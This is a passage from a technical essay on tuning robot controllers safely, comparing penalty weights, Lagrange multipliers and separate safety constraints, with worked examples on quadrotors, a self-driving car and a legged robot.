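It is not known how much the limit reduced performance. The limit of 0.5 rad/s was chosen by hand, without a search for the angular velocity at which the vehicle becomes dangerous. Some of the settings between the edge of the safe set and the crash may have been faster and still safe. Measuring the loss would require the final RMSE of the limited search and further searches with higher limits, such as 0.7 or 1.0 rad/s.

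### Flying circles

In the fourth search, the target moved around a circle of 1 m radius at 1 m/s. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the angular-velocity limit, applied it to both horizontal axes of the vehicle, and capped the RMSE at 0.2 m. Because the quadrotor always faced the centre of the circle, they reasoned that its angular velocity around those axes should ideally be zero and that any departure from zero would indicate unsafe behaviour.

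With its initial settings, the quadrotor lagged behind the target and flew too small a circle. With the smaller time constants found by the search, it tracked the circle much more closely. Every flight stayed within both limits.

Aggressive settings are less dangerous on the circle because the target never jumps. At the start of a one-metre step, a time constant of 0.3 s produces a commanded acceleration of 11.1 m/s². On the circle, a position error of 0.2 m contributes only 2.2 m/s² at the same time constant. Safe settings therefore depend on the task as well as the machine, and a setting that passes every test on the circle can still be unsafe when someone moves the target by a metre.

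The researchers then increased the speed. They extended the model to use results at one speed when making predictions for nearby speeds, and repeatedly chose the highest speed for which it already predicted a safe setting. They reached 1.8 m/s this way without a violation. Small time constants were best at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, where larger ones were best.

The cap on RMSE was the constraint that stopped them at 1.8 m/s. The acceleration needed to stay on a circle grows with the square of the speed, from 1.0 m/s² at 1 m/s to 3.2 m/s² at 1.8 m/s, and the quadrotor was reaching the limits of its actuators. The cap also allows less lag as the target speeds up. If the quadrotor follows the circle exactly but late, an error of 0.2 m corresponds to a lag of 0.20 s at 1 m/s and only 0.11 s at 1.8 m/s.

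So the bound on the performance objective was useful even in the experiments that exposed its weakness. Without it, the search could have gone on to speeds at which the quadrotor rotated gently but flew far from its intended path, which is also dangerous in a room with walls.

### Later studies

All of this evidence comes from one type of vehicle and one research group. It is hard to find a later hardware study that tunes the same controller with and without a separate constraint and reports numbers for both. Stenger and colleagues list ten hardware studies that learned constraints during the search, in addition to the sixteen with safe exploration, so one may exist among them. They also complain that researchers often evaluate these methods on individual case studies, which makes it hard to tell whether a result depends on favourable choices.

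The closest successor to the AR.Drone flights, also with a quadrotor flying a circle, is *Data-Driven Task-Specific Optimization of H∞ Controllers via Bayesian Optimization* (Manzoni and Lovera, 2025). Manzoni and Lovera first designed a cautious controller from a model of the vehicle, then used SafeOpt-MC to tune four of its gains for a circle of 1 m radius at 2 m/s. The score was the mean squared position error, and a separate constraint limited angular velocity to 10.5 rad/s. They ran the 30 search trials in simulation and flew the resulting controller afterwards.

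| Speed of the target | RMSE in flight, cautious controller | RMSE in flight, tuned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.376 m | 0.148 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.475 m | 0.217 m |

The tuned controller cut the error by more than half, even at 2.5 m/s, a speed the search had not used. But its gain margin, the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before it becomes unstable, fell from 22.5 to 16.2 dB (from a factor of about 13 to 6.5). The phase margin, which measures tolerance to delay-like shifts in timing, rose slightly from 57° to 62°. Both margins remained comfortable.

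These results show that a search with a separate constraint can still improve tracking a great deal. They can't show that the constraint prevented anything, because Manzoni and Lovera report no search without it. They also don't show whether the search would have been safe on hardware. To fit the model, Manzoni and Lovera first sampled 35 settings spread across the whole range, which is harmless in simulation but could easily crash a real quadrotor. Their limit is also 21 times higher than the earlier limit of 0.5 rad/s, and it represents the physical limits of their vehicle, whereas the earlier one was meant to catch the first signs of oscillation.

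Other comparisons keep a safety rule in place throughout and vary something else. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) deals with a vehicle whose behaviour changes during tuning, for example because someone alters the gains of its inner controller. Battery life limited its hardware experiments to 16 or 20 rounds, which compared the method with SafeOpt and a known safe controller. These results help in choosing between safe methods, but they don't include an unconstrained search.

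*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) tests its two proposed methods on a quadcopter-tuning problem, and neither violated the constraints. A rival method, constrained expected improvement, which requires only the final settings to satisfy the constraints, did violate them during the search. A separate constraint is therefore not enough on its own, and the tuning method must also respect it during the search.

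The one direct measurement of the value of separate safety information comes from mathematical test functions, not a machine. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) studies searches in which a person watches two experiments and chooses the better one. In its version, the person can also report a crash, and the algorithm then ranks that setting below every successful one. On the test functions, this reduced the number of crashes by 63% compared with the same search without crash reports. The paper also applies the method to three robots, including a quadcopter that performs backflips. The method doesn't guarantee safety, and it has to try bad settings to learn from them, so it suits machines that can survive a few crashes.

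Unlike the AR.Drone searches with a separate limit, some constrained searches have violated their safety limits. Stenger and colleagues cite work on autonomous racing by Wischnewski and others, who reported safety violations caused by incorrect fixed values in their Gaussian process, such as its length scales. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports violations mainly while the search was expanding its safe set, when it deliberately tries settings near the boundary. Wider confidence bounds or a stricter limit reduce these violations but require more experiments. For safety-critical machines, the paper recommends adding physical interlocks and an emergency shutdown that work independently of the search.

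## Choosing between a penalty and a separate constraint

A controller can earn a good tracking score even when it moves the machine violently. The usual way to correct the score without adding a second one is to include a penalty, a term that lowers the score when the machine does something undesirable, multiplied by a weight that the engineer chooses. The search then needs no second model or new algorithm.

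### What a penalty can do

Suppose the quadrotor must not tilt by more than 20° during the ideal one-metre step with ζ = 0.8. At 20° it can accelerate at 9.81 × tan 20° ≈ 3.57 m/s² without losing height. Its first commanded acceleration is 1/τ², so the time constant τ must be at least 0.53 s. The total squared error is 1.1125 τ, so the smallest allowed τ, 0.53 s, gives the lowest error within the limit.

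Now drop the limit and add a penalty of λ times the first commanded acceleration. (Squared error is a cost, so the penalty raises it instead of lowering a score.) The search then minimises

penalised cost = 1.1125 τ + λ/τ²

and the minimum lies where τ³ = 2λ/1.1125. With λ = 0.083 this gives τ = 0.53 s and a tilt of 20°, exactly where the limit would have put it. Because the penalty depends on the peak acceleration, a brief violent moment counts in full.

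However, we could calculate the weight of 0.083 only because we already knew the answer. Otherwise, an engineer has to guess a weight, tune the controller, check the tilt and guess again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe this procedure for a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters equal to zero. Finding a weight that achieved this without removing far more than half took seven complete training runs. On a robot, the engineer can rescore old flights with each new weight, but each weight also gives a different best setting, which the engineer then has to test in flight.

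### The same weight on another task

A weight that works for one step length fails for others. The table keeps λ = 0.083 and changes only the distance.

| Length of step | Time constant with the lowest penalised cost | Resulting tilt | Smallest time constant within the 20° limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.67 s | 7° | 0.37 s |
| 1 m | 0.53 s | 20° | 0.53 s |
| 2 m | 0.42 s | 49° | 0.75 s |

The two-metre step needs a slower controller to stay within the limit, but the penalised search picks a faster one, because doubling the step quadruples the squared error but only doubles the initial acceleration. On the half-metre step, the same penalty weight makes the quadrotor needlessly slow. Penalising the square of the acceleration would make both terms grow at the same rate. The search would then choose 0.53 s for every step, which would still tilt the quadrotor by 36° on the two-metre step.

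A penalty weight trades acceleration against squared error, but it does not enforce the 20° limit as a constraint would. At λ = 0.083, the search accepts another 1 m/s² of acceleration whenever this reduces squared error by more than 0.083 m²·s. A longer step offers larger reductions, so the same weight can allow more acceleration.

The penalised cost doesn't show how safe a setting is. On the one-metre step, time constants of 0.40 and 0.72 s both give a penalised cost of 0.96, although one tilts the vehicle by more than 32° and the other by 11°. A threshold on the penalised cost would therefore accept both or reject both.

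Ramirez and colleagues also argue for a separate constraint on grounds of accountability. A colleague can see and question a decision to raise a tilt limit from 20° to 25°, but lowering a penalty weight from 0.083 to 0.05 looks like routine tuning, even though it also relaxes the requirement.

### Problems that no weight can solve

The step example is a favourable one, because some weight does give the right answer. This is always so when the cost and the constraint are both convex, meaning roughly that their graphs curve upwards like a bowl, and a multiplier exists at the solution. Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem in which every weight fails:

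minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2

The cost falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x that the limit permits, which is π/6, with a cost of 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the quantity to minimise becomes cos x + c sin x. This curve bulges upwards for any weight c, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the lowest point is at π/2, where sin x is twice its limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where the limit holds easily but the cost is 1. No choice of c gives π/6.

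Tuning with a weighted sum misses every solution that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve between performance and the constraint. An engineer would have to trace the curve near the machine's limit to find out whether it has such a dent there, and that amounts to solving the constrained problem.

### Learning a penalty by incurring it

Even a perfectly chosen penalty weight affects only which setting the search finally selects. It does not make the search itself safe, because the penalty at an untried setting can be measured only by flying with that setting. In the two-gain quadrotor search, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have tried unstable gains first, so a penalty for crashing would have entered the data only after the crash.

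A penalty such as λ/τ² is an exception, because an engineer can compute it before the flight. But an engineer who can calculate in advance which settings are dangerous can also remove them from the tuning range.

A separate safety constraint has its own measurements, model and confidence bound. The search can therefore exclude a setting from flight tests until the lower bound on its safety margin is above zero.

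A crashed run often has no meaningful score, so a common remedy is to discard its data and give every crash the same large penalty. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* that choosing the penalty takes expert knowledge. For a four-legged robot that falls while learning to jump, the engineer has to study its motion and pick a number well apart from the scores of successful jumps. Stenger and colleagues note a conflicting requirement. The score should change smoothly at the border between crashed and successful runs, because a Gaussian process fits smooth functions best.

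A large crash penalty makes the score drop sharply at that border. Suppose successful flights score between −1 and 1, and every crash scores −10. We model the score with the Gaussian process from the table of confidence bounds, with κ = 1 and σ = 0.1. After a single crash, it predicts −4.8 for a setting one length scale away, with an upper bound of −3.0. Even if that setting were good, its upper bound would be below the score of the worst successful flight.

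If a second flight, half a length scale from the crash, then scores 0.5, the model's predicted score rises steeply between the two points and keeps rising past the second. Half a length scale further on, the prediction is 3.7, which no flight can reach. The search may then waste flights looking for high scores that don't exist. A shorter length scale would let the model fit the sharp drop in score at the crash, but each flight would then give information about fewer neighbouring settings. A smaller penalty would reduce the drop, but a crash might then score no worse than a clumsy flight.

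Some tasks have a natural penalty that doesn't create a sudden drop in the score. For walking robots, researchers have used the distance covered before a fall as the score, so an early fall scores worse than a late one. Marco and colleagues instead give a failed run no score and record the failure in a model of the constraint.

### Adjusting the weight until the limit holds

Instead of guessing a weight, an algorithm can change it in response to the measured violation. The weight is then called a Lagrange multiplier. For the one-metre step, the algorithm works with

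L = 1.1125 τ + λ × (1/τ² − 3.57)

It finds the τ with the lowest L, compares the acceleration with the limit of 3.57 m/s², and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (acceleration − 3.57))

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when the quadrotor exceeds the limit and falls when the quadrotor is below it, but never goes below zero.

With η = 0.01 and a first guess of λ = 0.02, the best τ is 0.33 s and the tilt is 43°. The update raises λ to 0.076, which gives 21°, then to 0.078, which gives 20.7°, and eventually λ settles at 0.0825, which gives 20°. For the two-metre step, the same rule settles at λ = 0.47, nearly six times as large. The engineer still has to set the tilt limit but no longer has to choose λ for each step.

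In this run, the weight rose only because the tilt exceeded the limit. On hardware, the algorithm would have had to tilt the vehicle too far repeatedly to learn the correct weight. Lagrange multipliers correct the final setting, but they don't make the trials leading to it any safer.

The multiplier method is also less sensitive to its step size than a fixed penalty is to its weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, they reached the target in 15 cases. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable weight. On the cosine problem, the plain multiplier method doesn't converge, because L still bulges upwards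 for every weight. They had to damp the updates with a PI controller, whose second term responds to the accumulated violation.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that maps a robot's situation to its next action, to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on other quantities. De Cooman and Suykens (2024) show in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* that such limits correspond to changes in the reward, and their algorithm learns these changes during training. They warn that changing the reward by hand to improve behaviour in one situation can cause unexpected behaviour in others.

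*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) turned the multiplier rule into a widely applicable algorithm, RCPO. At each step the robot receives its reward minus λ times a cost, such as the torque it used. Training updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, raising λ while the measured value of the constrained quantity exceeds its limit. The proof that training converges to a policy within the limit assumes, roughly, that some small change can improve any policy that violates it. The proof doesn't guarantee the best policy within the limit.

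"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25% to prolong motor life. The table gives average torque, with the reward in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 24.0% (73) |
| Walker | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 25.2% (592) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2,611) | 15.7% (866) | 26.0% (1,139) |
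| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1,152) | 24.3% (606) |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 26.7% (1,547) |
| Ant | 36.7% (1,313) | 16.6% (1,012) | 15.2% (1,032) |

The fixed weight was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, and too strong for the half-cheetah, which earned almost no reward. A larger weight didn't reliably help, since raising it to 100 increased the humanoid's torque to 30.5%. RCPO came much closer to the limit on most robots, though it finished slightly above 25% on three of the six. But the walker met the limit with no penalty at all, and earned more than five times as much reward that way as with RCPO.

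### A monitoring task that no weighted reward can specify

A multiplier method still trains the robot on a weighted sum at every moment. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple task for which this isn't enough.

A robot moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

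A designer might try to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward that gives the robot 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every other step. R₁ and R₂ share the remaining half of the time, so at best each gets a quarter.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot goes to R₁ and stays there. If λ₂ is above 1 and the larger, it stays in R₂.
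- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the robot is. The coin-tossing policy then earns the maximum, but so does every other policy, including one that never leaves R₁.

Setting both weights to the same value above 1 doesn't help, because nothing in the reward then makes the robot spend a third of its time in R₀. Whatever the weights, the policy the designer wants is at best one of several that earn the highest reward.

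The fix is to let the robot observe the multipliers as if they were part of its surroundings, which is called state augmentation. During training, the robot learns a good response to every combination of multipliers. During operation, the multipliers keep changing to track how much more time the robot needs to spend in each place. The multiplier for R₁ rises while the robot has spent less than a third of its recent time there and falls while it has spent more. When this multiplier passes 1 and is the larger of the two, the robot goes to R₁ and stays until the multipliers change enough to alter its response.

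Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this for 1,000 periods of ten steps. No single period met the requirement, but the average time in R₁ was exactly a third. They proved that the long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability one if some policy satisfies them with some margin, rewards are bounded and each period gives an unbiased measurement. In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met the requirements.

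The guarantee holds only while the multipliers keep changing. An engineer can't stop the process, save the current policy and expect it to satisfy the limits. This is a serious obstacle for controller tuning, which is supposed to end with one fixed set of gains.

### A robot trained with constraints alone

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels, and its task was to stand up from a random pose without damaging itself. They set the reward to zero and wrote the whole task as five kinds of constraint:

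- At the final moment, every hip angle is within 0.001 rad of its target and every knee position within 1 mm.
- The robot doesn't fall over.
- Its body doesn't touch the floor.
- No hip joint turns faster than 2.0 rad/s.
- The body is level at the end.

The weights were Lagrange multipliers, which changed during training. The weight for a level body rose at first, then fell once the robot had learned to finish level, which gave more influence to the constraints it still had trouble meeting.

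For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues designed five conventional rewards from the robot's pose and a penalty for falling. None of the resulting policies reached the upright pose in simulation, but a policy trained with only the pose and fall constraints did. They don't claim that no reward could work, and someone might have found one with more effort.

Adding constraints one at a time showed what each contributed. With constraints on pose, falling and floor contact only, the fastest hip movement averaged 8.9 rad/s over ten simulated runs. Adding the speed constraint reduced it to 1.1 rad/s. Adding the level-body constraint then raised it slightly, to 1.7 rad/s, but reduced the final roll and pitch from about 4° to less than 0.1°. Floor contact never disappeared completely and was 0.6% with all five constraints.

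The policy then ran on the real robot without further training, and the robot stood up from all ten poses used in the simulation tests and from nine harder ones with the knees extended. This is good evidence that limits in physical units can be easier to write than a reward, but it comes from one robot and one task, and all the learning took place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. The approach also needs a task with a definite end state. Ishihara and colleagues expect it to work poorly when the goal is only to maximise something, such as walking speed, and suggest combining rewards with constraints for such goals.

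### When one number is enough

A penalty suits cases where no level of the quantity is unacceptable. For example, an engineer may want a robot to use less energy without being able to name an amount that would be too much. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a hard limit would then impose a more definite cutoff than the problem has. Penalties also work with any standard optimiser, and moderate tuning of the weight is often enough. Saving computing time is a weaker reason to use a penalty, since adding multipliers increased training time by only about 5% in one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests and less than 2% in another.

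A theorem also supports using weights in constrained reinforcement learning. The duality gap is the difference between the best reward achievable under the limits and the bound on it that the best choice of weights gives. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare, a result known as strong duality. This holds because policies can be mixed. For any two policies, a third exists whose reward and constraint values are the averages of theirs, so the trade-off curve has no dents.

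The monitoring task satisfies this theorem. With both weights equal to 1, the bound is exactly a third, which is the best possible share of time in R₀. The weights therefore give the value of the best policy without identifying the policy. The correct weights are sufficient to identify it when only one policy maximises the weighted reward.

Strong duality is less useful for tuning a few gains. The theorem applies to optimization over all possible policies, and Paternain and colleagues extend it, with a small error, to neural networks flexible enough to imitate nearly any policy. A controller with two gains lacks that flexibility, and averaging two sets of gains doesn't average their behaviour. Strong duality can also fail when the model of the machine is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives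 an example in which the duality gap is positive with model uncertainty and zero without it.

There is another kind of penalty that avoids most of these difficulties, because it applies only to the excess over the limit:

penalised cost = squared error + c × max(0, acceleration − 3.57)

This is an exact penalty. In the step example, any weight c above the Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer as the constraint, so the engineer only needs to choose a large enough weight. With c = 1, the best time constants are 0.53 s for one metre and 0.75 s for two, and the same weight works for steps of up to about 2.7 m. The penalty needs its sharp corner at the limit. Squaring the excess would make the function smoother, but would move the best setting slightly beyond the limit, to 21° of tilt for the two-metre step.

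An exact penalty contains the limit, so the engineer still has to choose one. The penalty also puts a kink in the score at the limit, where the Gaussian process's accuracy matters most. Modelling the error and the acceleration separately and combining them afterwards avoids fitting the kink, but the engineer then already has the limit and the acceleration model that a separate constraint requires.

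Stenger and colleagues describe a third option, multi-objective optimisation, for when the engineer knows neither the right weight nor the right limit. The search maps the trade-off between the two quantities, and the engineer then picks a point on it. On hardware, mapping the whole trade-off includes flying controllers that move the machine violently, so this option suits quantities such as energy use better than those that can break the machine.

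### Limits on an average and limits on each run

The limits in constrained reinforcement learning usually apply to an average over time, over runs or over both. An average is appropriate for the monitoring task and for motor wear, which builds up gradually, so a hard minute followed by an easy one may do no more harm than two moderate ones.

An average is the wrong quantity to constrain for a collision or a dangerous tilt, even if the algorithm averages the maximum from each flight. A quadrotor that alternates between flights with peak tilts of 10° and 30° satisfies a 20° limit on the average peak, but exceeds 20° on every second flight.

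To limit individual runs, an engineer can score each run 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't, then set a constraint that caps the average score, which is the probability of a violation. Tessler and colleagues did this for a simulated Mars rover, whose probability of hitting a rock had to stay below 1% in the stricter of two versions. That risk may be acceptable for a trained policy on a short mission, but if every flight in a tuning search carried a 1% risk of a crash, a search of 30 flights would have a 26% chance of at least one crash.

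## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

A separate safety constraint protects a machine only from the dangers it measures, so the engineer has to choose the measurements before the search starts. The work goes in this order:

1. List the ways the machine or its surroundings could come to harm.
2. For each one, find a signal that changes before the harm occurs.
3. Reduce the signal to one number per experiment, usually by taking its worst moment.
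4. Subtract that number from the limit to get the constraint function g. For a quantity that has to stay large, such as a distance, subtract the limit from the number instead.

The signal has to change before a failure happens, because a safe search gets most of its data from experiments that went well. A bump sensor reads zero in every safe flight, including the last one before a collision, so its readings can't help a model predict the collision. For most hazards, the worst value recorded during an experiment is the right summary, because an average can hide it.

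### Five hazards

The table applies the procedure to five common hazards. The numbers in the examples below it are original calculations unless a source is named.

| Hazard | Signal | Constraint function g |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting an obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Smallest distance − required clearance |
| Oscillation | Angular velocity | Limit − largest angular velocity |
| No motor power left for corrections | Motor command before clipping | Longest time allowed at the motor's limit − longest unbroken time there |
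| Running past the target | Position beyond the target | Allowed overshoot − furthest overshoot |
| Overheating motor | Motor current | Continuous current rating − root-mean-square current |

The required clearance from an obstacle has to include half the vehicle's width, since the cameras track a single point on it, and the distance the vehicle can travel between two samples, which is about 3 cm at 2 m/s and 70 samples a second. The risk at a given distance also depends on speed. A quadrotor that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 0.38 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so at 0.5 m from a wall it has only 12 cm to spare. At 0.3 m/s it needs less than 2 cm to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance from the measured distance at every sample and taking the smallest result distinguishes a near miss from a gentle approach.

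Angular velocity is simpler because a gyroscope measures it directly. One constraint can cover several axes. Manzoni and Lovera took the larger of the peak angular velocities about their quadrotor's two horizontal axes and subtracted it from a single limit.

To measure motor saturation, the engineer needs the motor command from before the software clips it. The motor's actual output never exceeds its limit, so a constraint on it would never be violated. The fraction of time at the limit, which Mishra and colleagues penalised, doesn't show how long each saturation lasts. Ten per cent of a five-second flight could be fifty separate hundredths of a second, which is probably harmless, or half a second in which the quadrotor can't correct anything. The longest unbroken time at the limit distinguishes the two cases.

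As the damping ratio falls, overshoot rises slowly at first and then steeply. In the ideal one-metre step, it is zero at a damping ratio of 1.0, 0.2 cm at 0.9, 1.5 cm at 0.8, 4.6 cm at 0.7 and 9.5 cm at 0.6. Flights at 1.0 and 0.9 look nearly identical, so a model fitted to them could easily miss the steep rise at lower ratios. An engineer who constrains overshoot should therefore change the damping ratio in small steps, or set the limit low enough that the search reaches it where the curve is still shallow.

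Temperature is an exception to the rule about the worst moment. Suppose a motor starts at 20 °C, fails above 80 °C, and warms with a time constant of 300 s. A setting that would eventually heat it to 140 °C warms it by only 2 °C in a five-second flight, so even the highest temperature in the flight looks harmless. The current changes at once, and its root-mean-square value predicts the final temperature well, because heating is proportional to the square of the current and the motor's slow response averages out brief peaks. Here the eventual rise is 120 °C and only 60 °C is allowed, so the root-mean-square current is √2 times its limit.

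### Constraints that need no experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an engineer who can calculate a safety function in advance can simply remove the unsafe settings from the search range.

Mishra and colleagues' simulated joint shows how much this can remove. In their standard case, the joint has to move by one unit and the actuator accepts commands between −10 and 10. A purely proportional controller starts with a command equal to its gain K_p, so any K_p above 10 saturates the actuator immediately. Stability alone would have allowed gains up to 199. If the controller also integrates the error over time, with an integral gain K_i, their analysis adds another bound:

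K_i < (1 + K K_p) / (K Δt)

With K = 1, Δt = 0.01 s and K_p = 9, the integral gain must stay below 1,000. The search can exclude settings outside these bounds.

A calculated bound is only as accurate as its model. The stability limit of 199 assumes that measurements reach the controller without delay. With a delay of one sample, the same joint becomes unstable at a gain of 100, and with a delay of three samples, at about 45. Mishra and colleagues included delays of up to three samples when they tested their gains on randomly varied models, which is a sensible way to check how far a bound can be trusted.

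Analytical stability margins can also serve as constraints, as Stenger and colleagues note. For example, an engineer might require the model to remain stable at up to twice the loop gain. Experiments would then need to cover only what the model leaves out, such as vibration from sensor noise, loose gears, or tyres losing grip.

### Starting from a cautious design

Manzoni and Lovera designed their cautious controller by fitting a linear model to the quadrotor's behaviour near steady flight and then choosing gains by H∞ synthesis, which limits the loop's worst response over all frequencies. They set limits on the position error at each frequency and on the control input, and a solver found gains that met these limits as well as possible.

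The resulting controller flew a circle of 1 m radius at 1 m/s with an RMSE of 0.100 m, which the researchers considered satisfactory. At 2 m/s, the vehicle was outside the conditions the linear model describes, and it tracked poorly. The search for better gains started from this cautious controller, which served as the initial safe set.

| Gain | Cautious design | Range searched | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
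| Position | 0.902 | 0 to 2 | 1.833 |
| Velocity | 0.153 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.288 |
| Velocity, integral | 0.215 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.013 |
| Velocity, derivative | 0.0109 | 0 to 0.012 | 0.005 |

The top of each range was 1.1 to 2.2 times the cautious gain, so the search could not try far higher gains. The tuned position and velocity gains ended near the top of their ranges, which suggests that a wider range might have allowed even better tracking.

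Manzoni and Lovera could have used the model to narrow the search further. They calculated stability margins only for the cautious and the tuned controllers. With 25 values for each gain, there were 390,625 combinations, and at a millisecond each, a computer could calculate the margins for all of them in under seven minutes. They could then have discarded every combination with a gain margin below, say, 12 dB before the first trial. The tuned controller, at 16.2 dB, would have passed. They suggest adding stability conditions as constraints where these are known.

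But even with a good model, you still need measurements. The cautious controller followed the 2 m/s circle with an RMSE of 0.205 m in simulation and 0.376 m in flight. If a simulated distance to a wall were wrong by a similar amount, a clearance that looked sufficient could disappear in flight.

### Steering a car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed track with two straights and two bends. The score combined the average tracking error with the largest cross-track error, the sideways distance between the middle of the rear axle and the planned path. They set two safety constraints:

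- The cross-track error must never exceed 2 m, so that the car stays on the track.
- After a disturbance on the straight, the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis) must never exceed 0.2 rad/s.

The disturbance was a virtual 1 m cross-track error, which the software added while the car was driving straight at about 55 km/h. The controller responded as if a gust of wind or a sudden steering movement had pushed the car sideways. At that speed, a yaw rate of 0.2 rad/s corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 3.1 m/s².

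The test exposes a danger that ordinary driving might not. In simulation, Menn and colleagues show a setting that follows the path closely through the bends but makes the car oscillate on the straight. The score covers only the part of the lap before the disturbance, so it doesn't reflect the oscillation afterwards.

They also had good reason to apply the yaw-rate limit only on the straight. A car taking a bend of 30 m radius at 30 km/h has to turn at 0.28 rad/s, so applying the same limit to the whole lap could rule out correct cornering.

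On the real car, a search over one controller setting improved the score by 70% in 15 trials. A second search, over all three settings, started from safe values found by the first and improved the score by about another 28% in 13 trials. Neither search violated a constraint. No search on the car left out the yaw-rate limit for comparison.

### Tuning a walking robot

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six gains on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. The score added up the squared tracking errors of the joints over the whole experiment. The safety constraint also used tracking error, but at its worst moment:

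g = v₀ − largest value of (sum of the squared joint-angle errors)

Here v₀ is the limit, and the sum runs over the twelve joints. A run with one bad stumble can have a good score and still violate the constraint. So a different summary of the same signal may be enough for a separate constraint, without another sensor.

However, the sum of squared errors over the joints can hide a large error in one joint. An error of 0.1 rad in all twelve joints gives about the same sum as an error of 0.35 rad in one joint and none in the others. If a single joint can hit its end stop, the engineer should take the largest error over the joints as well as over time.

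Widmer and colleagues tuned the gains for a trot and then for a crawl, with 50 learning steps for each, and ran the whole experiment three times on the robot without a violation. If each step was one trial, that makes 300 trials without a violation, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. In simulation, their safe searches also had no violations, while a search without constraints exceeded the limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl.

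They left joint velocity out of the constraint. The robot's software estimates velocity by subtracting successive joint angles, which adds errors, and a constraint on the worst moment would pick out the largest one. Instead, they added a penalty on joint velocity to the score, which visibly reduced motor vibration.

### Setting the limit

The limit has to lie between what the task requires and the point where harm begins. A quadrotor flying a circle of 1 m radius at 2 m/s has to accelerate towards the centre at 4 m/s², which takes a tilt of 22°. The direction of the tilt has to rotate as the vehicle goes round, which requires an angular velocity of about 0.76 rad/s if the vehicle keeps facing the same way. The limit of 0.5 rad/s from the AR.Drone step would make the task impossible. Manzoni and Lovera's limit of 10.5 rad/s is about 14 times what the circle needs, so it would exclude only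 very violent flights.

The engineer can estimate where harm begins from a manufacturer's rating, records of past failures, or tests on a tethered machine. The engineer then subtracts a margin, because results vary between runs of the same setting. Suppose harm begins at 0.60 rad/s and the peak angular velocity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 rad/s. A margin of three standard deviations puts the limit at 0.60 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.51 rad/s.

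The table shows what different margins achieve if the peaks follow a normal distribution and every run uses a setting whose average peak is exactly at the limit. In a real search, many runs would use settings further inside the limit, so these figures are pessimistic.

| Margin in standard deviations | Limit | Chance that one run exceeds 0.60 rad/s | Chance of at least one such run in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
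| 0 | 0.60 rad/s | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.57 rad/s | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.54 rad/s | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.51 rad/s | 0.13% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.48 rad/s | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The standard deviation is an estimate. If it comes from ten runs, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.049 rad/s (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and a margin of three standard deviations would then put the limit at 0.45 rad/s. With 30 runs, the limit would be about 0.48 rad/s. That extra room may justify twenty more gentle flights at the starting setting.

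The spread may also grow as the controller becomes more aggressive. Suppose the ten runs used a gentle setting with an average peak of 0.30 rad/s, and the spread is always a tenth of the peak. At 0.51 rad/s the standard deviation is then 0.051 rad/s, and about 4% of runs, rather than 0.13%, exceed 0.60 rad/s. Keeping three standard deviations of margin would require a limit of 0.46 rad/s. Once the search gets near the limit, repeating a few runs there shows whether the spread has grown.

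### When g describes the average run

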